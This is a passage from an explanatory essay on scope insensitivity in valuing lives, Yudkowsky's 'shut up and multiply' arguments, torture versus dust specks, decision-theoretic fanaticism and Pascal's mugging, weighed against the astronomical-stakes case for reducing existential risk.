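The economist Richard Carson, who had led Alaska's survey of the damage from the *Exxon Valdez*, disputed that people are generally insensitive to scope in such surveys. In a 1997 review, he listed many surveys in which people offered more money for larger benefits, and he blamed the failures to find this effect largely on poor design, such as vague descriptions and hurried interviews. Both sides had worked for parties to the oil spill case, so funding is no reason to trust one more than the other.

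In 1993, a government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow proposed that a survey should count as unreliable if its answers responded inadequately to scope, but it did not specify how large a response would be adequate. In a survey about drinking water that Yudkowsky cites, raising the risk of death by a factor of 600 raised the average amount respondents offered to pay from $3.78 to $15.23. With enough respondents, a statistical test would detect this fourfold increase, even though it is far smaller than the increase in risk.

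Economists don't expect offers to rise in exact proportion. Households have limited budgets, and saving more birds may matter less once the species is safe. Peter Diamond suggested a stricter test that allows for this. Suppose a household would pay $60 to clean up one lake and, having paid that, another $50 to clean up a second. It should pay $110 for both together. If it offers only $70, it has responded to scope, but its answers don't add up. Desvousges and two co-authors argued in 2012 that few surveys had shown a response that was adequate as well as detectable.

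Carson's evidence rules out the claim that people ignore numbers entirely. But advocates of the astronomical argument can accept that evidence, since they need only the weaker claim that concern rises much more slowly than the number of lives.

### Refugee camps and single victims

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues tested how people value human lives when none of their own money is involved. They asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small country and to compare government programmes. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students first compared each of these with the same alternatives, rather than with each other, and rated the small-camp programme higher. When the researchers then asked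 where it was better to save the lives, 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger.

In the next study, 162 students decided whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They agreed to send it to a small camp 93% of the time and to a large one 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who mistakenly believed the plane would save more people in the small camp.

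In the last study, 165 students each played the head of a charitable foundation and set the minimum number of lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same answer for every disease, and their median was 100.

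But the pattern largely disappeared when the same students saw the options side by side. More than 60% then ranked the treatments by lives saved, even though the treatment that saved the most lives prevented only 7% of the deaths from its disease. Only 16% ranked them by the proportion saved.

The refugee experiments kept the number of people saved constant and varied the number in danger, so they measure how much the proportion saved influences people. That influence can favor the astronomical argument or count against it. Preventing extinction saves everyone, which should appeal to someone who cares about proportions, but cutting the risk by a hundred-millionth saves an expected hundred-millionth of all future lives, which would seem negligible to the same person.

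Research on single victims tests whether people respond more to a person than to a statistic. In *If I Look At The Mass*, titled after Mother Teresa's remark "If I look at the mass I will never act," the psychologist Slovic argues that caring people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person often become indifferent when that person is one of many. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews evidence that compassion sometimes even falls as the number of victims rises.

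In the best-known experiment, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey, then asked them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about $2.80 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave about $1.20. When the researchers first explained this effect, donations to Rokia fell to about $1.40, but donations in response to the statistics hardly changed.

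Maximilian Maier and two colleagues repeated this experiment in 2023 in a preregistered study of about a thousand people and found no advantage for the single victim. The donations were only hypothetical, so the difference might still appear with real money. The researchers also reanalysed earlier studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. In their own data, people gave about the same whether they read about one child or millions, which is a kind of scope insensitivity. The replication therefore undermines the claim that people give more to one victim than to many, but not the claim that the number of victims has little effect on how much they give.

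### Why concern might not grow with numbers

Daniel Kahneman and others have suggested that people judge a problem by picturing a typical case. A shopper who reads about the ponds imagines one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and the picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch have also proposed that people pay for the satisfaction of doing something good. They give enough to feel they have done their part, and that amount depends more on their income and character than on the number of birds.

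Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how the senses work. Just as a candle is obvious in a dark room but barely noticeable in a bright one, one death may seem to matter less when there are already many. They cite a study in which the felt size of a war's death toll grew in proportion to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. By that rule, nine times as many deaths feel about twice as bad. (They write "about three times", but that would need a power of 0.5.) When people in the same study read the totals as deaths per day, the power rose to 0.99, so their judgements became almost exactly proportional to the numbers.

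An article published by the British Academy explains this diminishing sensitivity as a result of experience. Most deadly events kill few people, so anyone who judges a death toll against the ones they have heard of will see a large difference between 1 and 10 deaths but little between 100,000 and 200,000. On this theory, people in countries that often suffer mass deaths should respond differently to large disasters.

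Diminishing sensitivity alone cannot explain the bird experiment. If offers rose with the number of birds to the power of 0.32, saving a hundred times as many birds should have raised the average offer from $80 to about $350. The nearly constant offers are better explained if shoppers relied on a single mental picture or were paying for satisfaction. But if they were paying for satisfaction, their offers are a poor measure of how much they think birds are worth, and so poor evidence that their moral judgements are mistaken.

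### Judging extinction and near-extinction

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested people's views of extinction directly in 2019, with 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British universities. Their version of Parfit's comparison had three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked these in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

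Most participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but only about a quarter of those who answered the basic version thought, like Parfit, that the second difference was greater. The researchers then varied the question:

- When the victims were zebras instead of humans, considerably more people judged extinction to be uniquely bad.
- The same happened when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them.
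- It also happened when the question reminded people of the long-term consequences, namely that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe but never from extinction.
- When people also learned that survivors would go on to build a far better world, about three-quarters agreed with Parfit.

The zebra and infertility versions draw less attention to immediate human deaths. Schubert, Caviola and Faber concluded that people usually judge extinction by those deaths and don't think about the future unless prompted. This is a problem of attention, which is different from knowing that a trillion lives are at stake and caring no more than if it were a billion. The finding is also encouraging for advocates, because many people changed their answers after reading a few sentences.

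The majority's first answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since someone with a person-affecting view would give it after careful thought. The last version of the question also added the assumption that the future will be wonderful, so people who agreed may value a good future without expecting one.

### Yudkowsky's case for calculating

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Scope insensitivity*, concluded from the bird experiment that people who want to do as much good as possible have to think about the numbers deliberately, because their feelings will respond only to a single struggling bird. In another essay that year, he admitted that helping one person had once made him feel as good as he could imagine feeling about saving the world, but he didn't think this was a reason to treat the two as equally important.

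His example is a man who pulls one child off a railway track and then stops to have a drink while a train approaches a second child. The man's excuse is that he has already saved a life, an immeasurably good deed. This is a terrible excuse because the second child's life matters as much as the first's. Yudkowsky concluded that we should save as many lives as we can, and that knowingly saving one when we could save two is as bad as murder. The comparison with murder goes beyond what the example shows, because it treats every failure to help as equivalent to killing. The more modest claim, that each further life counts as much as the one before, is enough for the astronomical argument.

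*Feeling Moral*, another of his essays, adds risk. Suppose 500 people are in danger and we can choose between two plans:

- **Plan A** saves 400 people for certain.
- **Plan B** has a 90% chance of saving all 500 and a 10% chance of saving no one.

Plan B saves 450 people on average, but Yudkowsky reports that most people choose Plan A. If we instead describe Plan A as letting 100 people die for certain, and Plan B as a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that all 500 do, most people choose Plan B. The outcomes are the same under both descriptions, so at least one of these preferences must come from the wording. Yudkowsky tells anyone who finds it cold to decide such matters by arithmetic to "shut up and multiply".

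He gives no source for what most people choose, but the pattern resembles an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1981. Participants chose between treatments for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When it described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment with 36 samples in 2014 and found the same effect at about half the size.

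Changing our minds when the wording changes is a mistake, but this doesn't tell us which answer was wrong. Someone who picks Plan A under both descriptions is perfectly consistent, and simply prefers a smaller sure benefit to a larger risky one. Yudkowsky needs a separate reason to reject that preference. *On expected utility, part 2* offers one that doesn't depend on psychology:

1. You would give up a certainty of saving one person for a coin flip that saves five on heads.
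2. You would give up a certainty of saving five people for a coin flip that saves fifteen on heads.
3. So you should give up a certainty of saving one person for two coin flips that save fifteen if both land heads, and nobody otherwise.

You could reach the third choice by accepting the first gamble and, if you won, exchanging the five lives for the second gamble. Anyone who finds both trades reasonable has some reason to accept the combined one, even though it has a 75% chance of saving nobody. But the same reasoning supports further trades, and thirty of them would leave about a one in a billion chance of saving anyone, which is getting close to the bet in Pascal's mugging. A person who refuses that bet may decide to reject one of the earlier trades.

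The better plan also depends on what we multiply. If the 500 people are the last humans alive, and 400 could rebuild civilization, Plan B carries a 10% risk of extinction. With an estimated 10^16 future lives at stake, that risk means an expected loss of 10^15 lives, which makes the extra 50 people irrelevant. The astronomical argument then favours Plan A, which Yudkowsky calls foolish in the ordinary case.

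### Torture and dust specks

Yudkowsky's most notorious example compares torturing one person for 50 years with a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) each getting a speck of dust in the eye, which irritates them for a moment. Most people who discussed the example preferred the dust specks. Yudkowsky thinks the torture is the lesser evil, and defends this with a sequence of comparisons.

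It is better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for a googol people to be tortured for one second less than 50 years each. It is also better for that googol of people to suffer than for a googol times as many to suffer slightly less. Each step makes each person's harm a little milder but multiplies the number of victims by a googol, so it seems to make things worse. At one second per step, reducing 50 years of torture to almost nothing takes about 1.6 billion steps. The number of victims would then have about 160 billion zeros, which is still tiny compared with a googolplex. That leaves plenty of room for more steps that reduce the last second of pain to a speck of dust.

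If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, the dust specks must be worse than the torture. Someone who disagrees has to reject one of those assumptions. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels used similar sequences in the 1990s to argue that "worse than" does not always carry over. Yudkowsky objects that such preferences are circular, like driving from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose. A person with circular preferences could keep exchanging one outcome for another they consider better and end up where they started.

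Many critics instead reject one of the steps. They think that no number of harms that don't ruin a life can add up to one that does. They have difficulty explaining how a one-second difference in pain could separate the two kinds of harm. People also accept small risks of very serious harm for trivial benefits, for example when they drive across town to save money. Alastair Norcross defended a conclusion like Yudkowsky's in 1997 with a similar point about speed limits, which trade some deaths for the convenience of many drivers.

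The critics can reply that a driver who takes a small risk for his own benefit isn't imposing a certain catastrophe on someone else. They can also point out that a speck of dust does no lasting harm at all. Nobody has a worse life because of it, so it isn't clear what there is to add up. (Yudkowsky's example excludes cases in which a speck causes a car crash.)

The astronomical argument doesn't depend on whether enough dust specks could be as bad as torture, because it mostly compares lives with lives. Someone can reject that claim about dust specks and still believe that a trillion deaths are far worse than a million. The question becomes more relevant when work on extinction gives each possible future person only a tiny extra chance of existing. A critic might regard each of those chances as a benefit too small to count against the certain death of someone alive today.

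### From unreliable feelings to astronomical value

The experiments involved thousands or, at most, millions of lives, and there is no good way to extend their results to 10^52. If concern grows roughly as the number of lives raised to the power 0.02, as the bird experiment implies, going from 10^10 to 10^52 lives would make us feel about seven times as much concern. With the power of 0.32 from the study of wars, we would feel more than ten trillion times as much. Neither estimate is meaningful for numbers that nobody can imagine. Defenders reasonably answer that they don't need a formula. If people's feelings can't distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000, they are unlikely to be accurate about 10^52 lives.

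Moral beliefs are harder to infer from what people offer to pay. A household that pays four cents per bird to save 2,000 would have to pay $340,000 a year to save all 8.5 million in the flyway, which hardly any could afford. Donors may also consider their fair share of the cost and expect others to contribute. But a budget limit would only explain why offers eventually stop rising, not why they are already the same for 2,000 birds as for 20,000. The students in the refugee studies also weren't spending their own money. The defenders therefore have a good answer, though their best evidence comes from the refugee studies rather than the more famous bird study.

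Even if the offers do reflect moral judgements, we can't tell which of them is wrong. Perhaps people should pay far more than $88 to save 200,000 birds, or perhaps they should pay only 88 cents to save 2,000. A defender can rightly reply that the ratio is wrong either way, and that priorities depend on ratios. But correcting the ratio may lead people to do less about small problems instead of more about large ones, as happened when Small and her colleagues explained the bias to donors. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* gives a reason to expect this, since it holds that information without feeling is meaningless to people and doesn't influence their judgement.

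The astronomical argument also multiplies numbers of lives by tiny probabilities, and people are poor judges of those too. In a model that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about money in 1992, people treat a 1% chance of winning as if it were about 5.5%. A very small probability p has roughly the weight p^0.61 in that model. Suppose that the felt value of saving N lives is N^a. Compared with saving N × p lives for certain, a chance p of saving N lives then feels more valuable by a factor of:

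- p^0.61 × N^a ÷ (N × p)^a = p^(0.61 − a)

For a probability of 10^-8, whether people undervalue or overvalue the gamble depends on a. If a is 0.32, as in the study of wars, they undervalue it by a factor of about 200. If a is 0.88, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for money, they overvalue it by a factor of about 145. Nobody has tested the model at such extremes, and people sometimes ignore very small chances altogether. But scope insensitivity can't by itself show that our intuitions undervalue a small chance to save a vast future, because the two biases push in opposite directions.

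Defenders can reply that if people misjudge both numbers and probabilities, they have another reason to write both down and multiply them. This works well in Yudkowsky's example of saving 500 people, which gives the probability as 90%. In the astronomical argument, somebody has to estimate the probability, and any error in the estimate carries over into the product. A person who can't feel the difference between 10^-8 and 10^-20 will probably find it hard to say which is more accurate.

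Discrediting a feeling also doesn't prove the opposite view. The experiments give us reason to distrust the sense that 10^52 lives matter little more than 10^16, but they don't show that 10^52 lives matter exactly 10^36 times as much. Average utilitarians, for example, reject that conclusion for reasons unrelated to how people picture large numbers.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues start from the belief that, in most circumstances, "a life is a life", and count departures from it as errors. Defenders support that belief with the case of the second child on the railway track. Her life is worth just as much to her however many other people there are, so it is hard to see why saving her should count for less. This is a strong argument about people who are in danger now, but someone with a person-affecting view will not extend it to people who may never exist. It also relies on an intuition about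 two children, a number small enough that defenders think our feelings about it are reliable. To apply the argument to 10^52 possible people, they need a principle about how value adds up, which the experiments do not provide.

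## Tiny probabilities, enormous values and fanaticism

On Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 possible lives, reducing existential risk by 10^-20 is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Decision theorists use the term "fanatic" for someone who would make such trades however long the odds.

### What fanaticism means

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as follows. For any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that:

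- a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain

The payoff V can depend on its probability ε, so a fanatic doesn't have to accept every long shot. A fanatic who maximizes the expected number of lives saved would choose saving one person for certain over a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion, because that chance saves only a thousandth of a life on average. But they would give up saving a thousand people for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10^15.

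Decision-theoretic fanaticism has little to do with fanaticism in the everyday sense. According to *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Locke, Hume, Shaftesbury and Kant thought of a fanatic as someone who is unwaveringly committed to an ideal, won't examine it rationally and believes it has some authority beyond reason. A decision-theoretic fanatic may expect to fail, welcome criticism and change course as soon as the odds change. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls nearly the same view "recklessness".

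Expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. The gamble has an expected value of ε × V, which is greater than v if:

- V > v ÷ ε

If value has no upper limit, some V is always large enough. The total view sets no limit, because twice as many equally good lives are twice as valuable. Wilkinson points out that most other theories of value don't set one either. On the average view, for example, longer and more blissful lives can raise the average without limit.

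Ordinary caution about risk doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone values saving N lives at only the square root of N, so that saving 100 lives is ten times as good as saving one. That person would still give up 100 certain lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than 10^26. To avoid fanaticism, they would need something stronger, such as an upper limit on value or a rule for ignoring small chances.

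### Pascal's mugging

In his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty. But if the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that the threat is real makes the expected loss from refusing far greater than five dollars.

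The obvious reply is that a bigger threat is less believable. Yudkowsky's worry was that its probability may not fall fast enough. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the preference for simple explanations, halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. It ignores how long the program would run or how much memory it would need, and a very short program can describe a very large number. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a notation in which each extra arrow repeats the previous operation:

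- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it

If adding an arrow takes ten more bits, the threat becomes about a thousand times less probable, while the number of victims rises from 7.6 trillion to a number with more digits than the universe has atoms. To keep the expected loss small, the listener would have to lower the probability by the same factor as the number of victims grows, and a rule based on the length of the description doesn't lower it that much.

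Bostrom, in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), turned the problem into a dialogue between the philosopher Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, which are worth one happy day to him. He isn't tempted by a promise of 20,000 livres tomorrow, so the mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life:

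- 10^18 days × 10^-16 = 100 days

Pascal hands over his wallet. His mistake may have been to name one probability for promises of every size, which let the mugger choose the payoff afterwards. Yudkowsky's version doesn't depend on this mistake, because the probability can fall as the threat grows. In a sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected utility estimates, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggings.

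In the original wager, Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinitely valuable eternity in heaven outweighs any finite reward, so the bet is bad only if the probability is exactly zero. Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite". Pascal could turn down the mugger's offer if he thought the chance of receiving the reward was below 10^-18, but for any probability above zero, there is a larger finite offer that he would accept. Refusing to reason about infinity therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

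Fanatics have trouble with infinite value too. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a tiny chance of a very long happy life is better than some sure good, the same chance of an endless happy life must be better as well. They imagine that our descendants are confident, but not certain, that infinite value is unattainable. Fanatics in that position would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to attain it instead of building an excellent finite utopia, and they might never stop looking.

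Pursuing infinite value might not change what fanatics should do today. A flourishing civilization would probably be in the best position to find something infinitely good, so reducing existential risk would make sense whether they were pursuing finite or infinite value. But their reasons would become strange. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, the main reason to avoid smoking might be that you could live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

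### The devil's bargains

In Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. That seems an excellent trade, and so does each further trade that multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

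The same thing can happen with lives saved. In this table, each swap multiplies the number of lives by 10^10 and the chance of success by 0.999:

| Swaps | Lives saved if the plan works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10^10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^6,930 | 50% |
| 2,301 | 10^23,010 | 10% |
| 27,617 | 10^276,170 | 1 in a trillion |

Someone can easily refuse a coin flip between saving many people and saving nobody. It is much harder to refuse ten billion times as many lives because the chance of success falls from 50% to 49.95%. Anyone who looks at the whole sequence has three choices:

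- **Recklessness:** accept that the last plan is better than the first, and that the same holds for any sure good and any tiny chance.
- **Timidity:** hold that at some point even a slight fall in the chance of success outweighs any increase in the payoff.
- **Intransitivity:** hold that each plan is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

These are the only three choices, because if every swap is an improvement and "better" carries over across swaps, the last plan is better than the first. Making the swaps smaller doesn't avoid this, since a larger number of them leads to the same chance.

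Timidity can require us to reject a plan even when we reach it through a series of changes that each seem like an improvement. A timid person might hold that no plan with a 9.9% chance of saving people, however many, is better than a plan with a 10% chance of saving 1,000. But adding a 0.1% chance of saving 999 people to a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 gives a plan that seems clearly better than the original. It saves at most one fewer person, and when it saves anyone, it nearly always saves ten times as many. We can repeat this change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and a 0.1% chance of saving nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final plan is better than the original, which the timid person denies.

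Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for suffering, since an extra year of misery doesn't seem less bad after the first million years. They don't examine intransitivity in detail. Anyone who accepts it must also accept the kind of circular preferences that Yudkowsky objected to in the dust-speck debate, but Beckstead and Thomas think the paradox makes it reasonable to take the idea more seriously.

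### Wilkinson's defence

Most people who accept fanaticism do so only because expected value theory implies it, but Wilkinson defends it on weaker assumptions. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria or on research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Freeman Dyson had suggested that such computers might run forever. The research has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives, and Wilkinson thinks it is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10^100.

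He admits that this seems absurd, but he doesn't trust people's intuitions about small chances. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that we live only once, so we can't expect our long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, and their gambles can average out even if one person's do not. This reply works for moderately long odds. But if each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived took a separate gamble at the odds Pascal gave the mugger, the chance of even one win would be only about 1 in 100,000.

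Another of Wilkinson's arguments is about scale. Suppose you would always save 1,000 people for certain rather than take a one-in-a-million chance of saving any larger number, but you would give up saving one person for certain to take that chance if it could save enough people. Multiplying the numbers of lives in the second choice by 1,000 turns it into the first, so if each life counts equally, it is odd to decide them differently. You could be consistent by refusing the gamble even when the sure benefit is as small as curing a headache. But then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that the lower chance of saving any number of lives is no better than the higher chance of curing a headache.

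Wilkinson's most serious charge is that people who reject fanaticism must let remote, irrelevant facts affect their choices. Philosophers already make this objection to the average view, on which the value of having a child today depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

Beckstead and Thomas give a simple example. A distant galaxy that we can't influence has a small chance p of containing n happy lives. We can choose between two plans for creating lives here. N is a trillion times n, and p is a trillion times q:

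| Total lives in both places | Chance p | Chance q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | n, all in the distant galaxy | n, all here | 0 |
| Second plan | n in the distant galaxy and N here | 0 | 0 |

The second plan creates a trillion times as many lives here as the first, with a trillion times the chance. When the distant lives are counted too, the first plan gives a chance of p + q that n lives exist in total, while the second gives the slightly smaller chance p of a much larger total. For some values of n, p and q, a timid person has to hold that no increase in the larger total makes up for its slightly smaller chance, and therefore that the second plan is no better than the first. If the distant lives were impossible, the second plan would obviously be better.

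Wilkinson shows that mere uncertainty about the past can have a similar effect. Compare saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number. Suppose you are so unsure how much good there was in ancient Egypt that your best guess has an even chance of being wrong by more than a million lives' worth, in either direction and with no limit on the error. Now choose any total for all the value in history:

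1. Saving one life makes the difference only if history would otherwise fall short of that total by less than one life. The chance of this is at most about 1 in 3 million.
2. The gamble makes the difference if it succeeds and history would otherwise fall short. For a total in the middle of the range, the chance is about 1 in 2 million.

If the distribution is a Cauchy distribution, which is very wide, and the payoff is large enough, the gamble gives a better chance than the alternative of reaching any total you choose. Almost everyone accepts the principle of stochastic dominance, under which an option with this property is better. So even someone who rejects fanaticism has to prefer the gamble while they are this uncertain about Egypt, though they might reject it if they knew the facts.

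Wilkinson's Indology Objection involves uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to discover. Someone who rejects fanaticism may know that they would judge the gamble no better than saving one life, whatever the archaeologists found. But until the digging is finished, they have to judge it better. Wilkinson thinks this is more irrational than fanaticism, and concludes that "the cure is worse than the disease".

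The argument requires that the possible values have no upper limit, which is hard to believe about a Bronze Age civilization with a limited population. The number of inhabited planets is a more plausible source of unlimited uncertainty about value. Wilkinson cites work by Tarsney suggesting that this uncertainty is enough to justify many gambles with odds as long as one in a billion. But Tarsney also argues in *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) that stochastic dominance stops requiring such gambles when the odds are long enough. He thinks either choice is then permissible, which fits his intuition that giving up a great deal of present good for a minuscule chance of an astronomical payoff is optional.

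### The St Petersburg game and Russell's reply

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, two people are saved, on the second four, on the third eight, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value:

- (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The expected number of people saved is infinite, although there is a 75% chance of saving four or fewer. Someone who maximizes expected value must therefore prefer the game to any result it could have. Even after saving a trillion people, they would trade that result for another game.

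Fanatics can't avoid this by giving up expected value. Beckstead and Thomas build a similar game from fanaticism alone. They start with any payoff, choose a second so large that a half chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, then a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A game that offers all of these chances is better than each of its possible results.

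Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied to both defences of fanaticism in 2023, using problems of this kind to argue that the general principles behind the defences are inconsistent with fanaticism. The Indology Objection relies on the principle that if you would reach the same verdict whatever you learned, you should reach it now. If there are two separate St Petersburg games, A and B, a fanatic who learned the result of B would prefer A, whatever that result was. By this principle, they should already prefer A to B. But the games are identical, so the same reasoning would also make them prefer B to A.

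The principle that we can ignore distant places leads to trouble too. Suppose we can help people on Earth and on another planet, and let Y be the number of people saved by one St Petersburg game:

- **Plan 1** saves Y people on each planet, or 2Y in total.
- **Plan 2** uses another coin toss to choose one planet, where it saves 2Y people. It saves two people on the other planet, so the total is 2Y + 2.

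Plan 2 always saves two more people than Plan 1. But on each planet, both plans have a 1/2 chance of saving two people, a 1/4 chance of saving four, a 1/8 chance of saving eight, and so on. If we could always judge what happens on one planet without considering the other, the plans would be equally good.

Russell also found that restricted versions of the principles still support fanaticism when combined with stronger assumptions elsewhere. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), Wilkinson replied that the argument's premises are defensible despite objections from Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

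The reply is effective against the Indology Objection, since both sides run into trouble only when the possible values have no limit. It is less effective against Beckstead and Thomas's distant-galaxy example, which has only three possible outcomes. Fanatics who maximize expected value have no difficulty with gambles that simple, but they would also hand their wallets to a mugger who promised a large enough reward, even if he was very unlikely to deliver it.

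### When one moral theory outweighs the rest

People are also uncertain which moral theory is right. One proposal, which philosophers call maximizing expected choiceworthiness, is to treat this like any other uncertainty. We multiply how good or bad an option is according to each theory by how confident we are in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. If far more is at stake under one theory than under the others, that theory can determine the choice even if we think it is almost certainly false.

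*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms in time. An unconscious person is in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, with a 50% chance that all are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which favours the left-hand room because going there saves two people on average. It has 1% credence in a theory that treats rescuing someone in plain view as a near-absolute duty.

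| Room | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes to the right-hand room. With these scores, the duty-based theory determines the robot's choice as long as the robot's credence in that theory is above about 1 in 9,000.

Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism mathematically as a property of methods for combining theories, and prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness has it to the greatest degree, which they call "Pascalian". They prefer methods such as choosing the option with the highest median score, with theories weighted by credence. Under that method, the robot goes to the left-hand room. Their proof makes the large assumption that we can compare the scores of different theories on a single scale, although nobody knows, for example, how many lives a broken duty is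 worth.

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular exchange rate. They suppose that your preferences and every theory you take seriously follow expected utility, and that you prefer one option to another if at least one of those theories ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your own scale of value is a weighted sum of the theories' scales. If one of those scales has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so giving any credence to a reckless theory makes your preferences reckless.

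Rejecting the total view may not avoid the astronomical-stakes argument for someone who weights the stakes under each moral theory by their credence in it. Suppose they are 99.9% confident in a person-affecting view, give the total view the remaining 0.1%, and count a life saved equally on both. If extinction would prevent 10^52 good lives, it counts as a loss of 10^49 lives, and concern for the eight billion people alive today hardly affects the result. But this method gives the same influence to theories on which a large future would be terrible because of the suffering it would contain. The decision then depends on which of two improbable theories has the larger product of credence and stakes, and few people could defend an exact credence in either.

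### Which versions of the argument need fanaticism

The following table compares the chance of making a difference under assumptions used by Greaves and MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom:

| Gamble | Chance that it pays off |
|---|---|
| $1 billion that removes 1% of a 10% risk from AI | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion that removes 1% of a 0.1% risk from AI | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same, if the long future that would justify it has only a 0.1% chance | 1 in 100 million |
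| A $10,000 share of the spending in the second row | 1 in 10 billion |
| Giving Bostrom's mugger the wallet | 1 in 10^16 |
| Bostrom's 10^-20 reduction in risk, with a 1% chance that the future is so large | 1 in 10^22 |

The first two rows don't depend on fanaticism. Governments and individuals often pay to prevent disasters with similar odds, and the spending in the first row does more good than malaria nets even if we count only people alive today. The third row is harder to accept, but people wear seat belts on short drives where the chance of a fatal crash is even lower.

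The fourth row looks worse mainly because it covers only one donor. A single voter has very little chance of deciding a national election, but voters together certainly decide it. Donors can similarly ask whether the whole billion dollars is worth spending and then pay their share. The comparison is imperfect because, on these assumptions, even the whole billion would probably make no difference.

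Even the last row doesn't require fanaticism, since someone can accept a gamble at 1 in 10^22 and refuse one at 1 in 10^100. Full fanaticism is needed only for the claim that any reduction in existential risk, however small, could outweigh any sure benefit. But people who refuse to pay the mugger because a 1 in 10^16 chance is too small to act on can't consistently accept Bostrom's calculation, where the chance is a million times smaller. They would need some other reason to treat the two cases differently, such as better evidence for the estimates.

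*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a mugging from existential risk itself. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the tiny chance that everyday actions could affect humanity's long-term future, rather than claiming magic powers. His argument relies on a very small probability, and he would also have to explain why buying the beer is more likely to help the future than to harm it.

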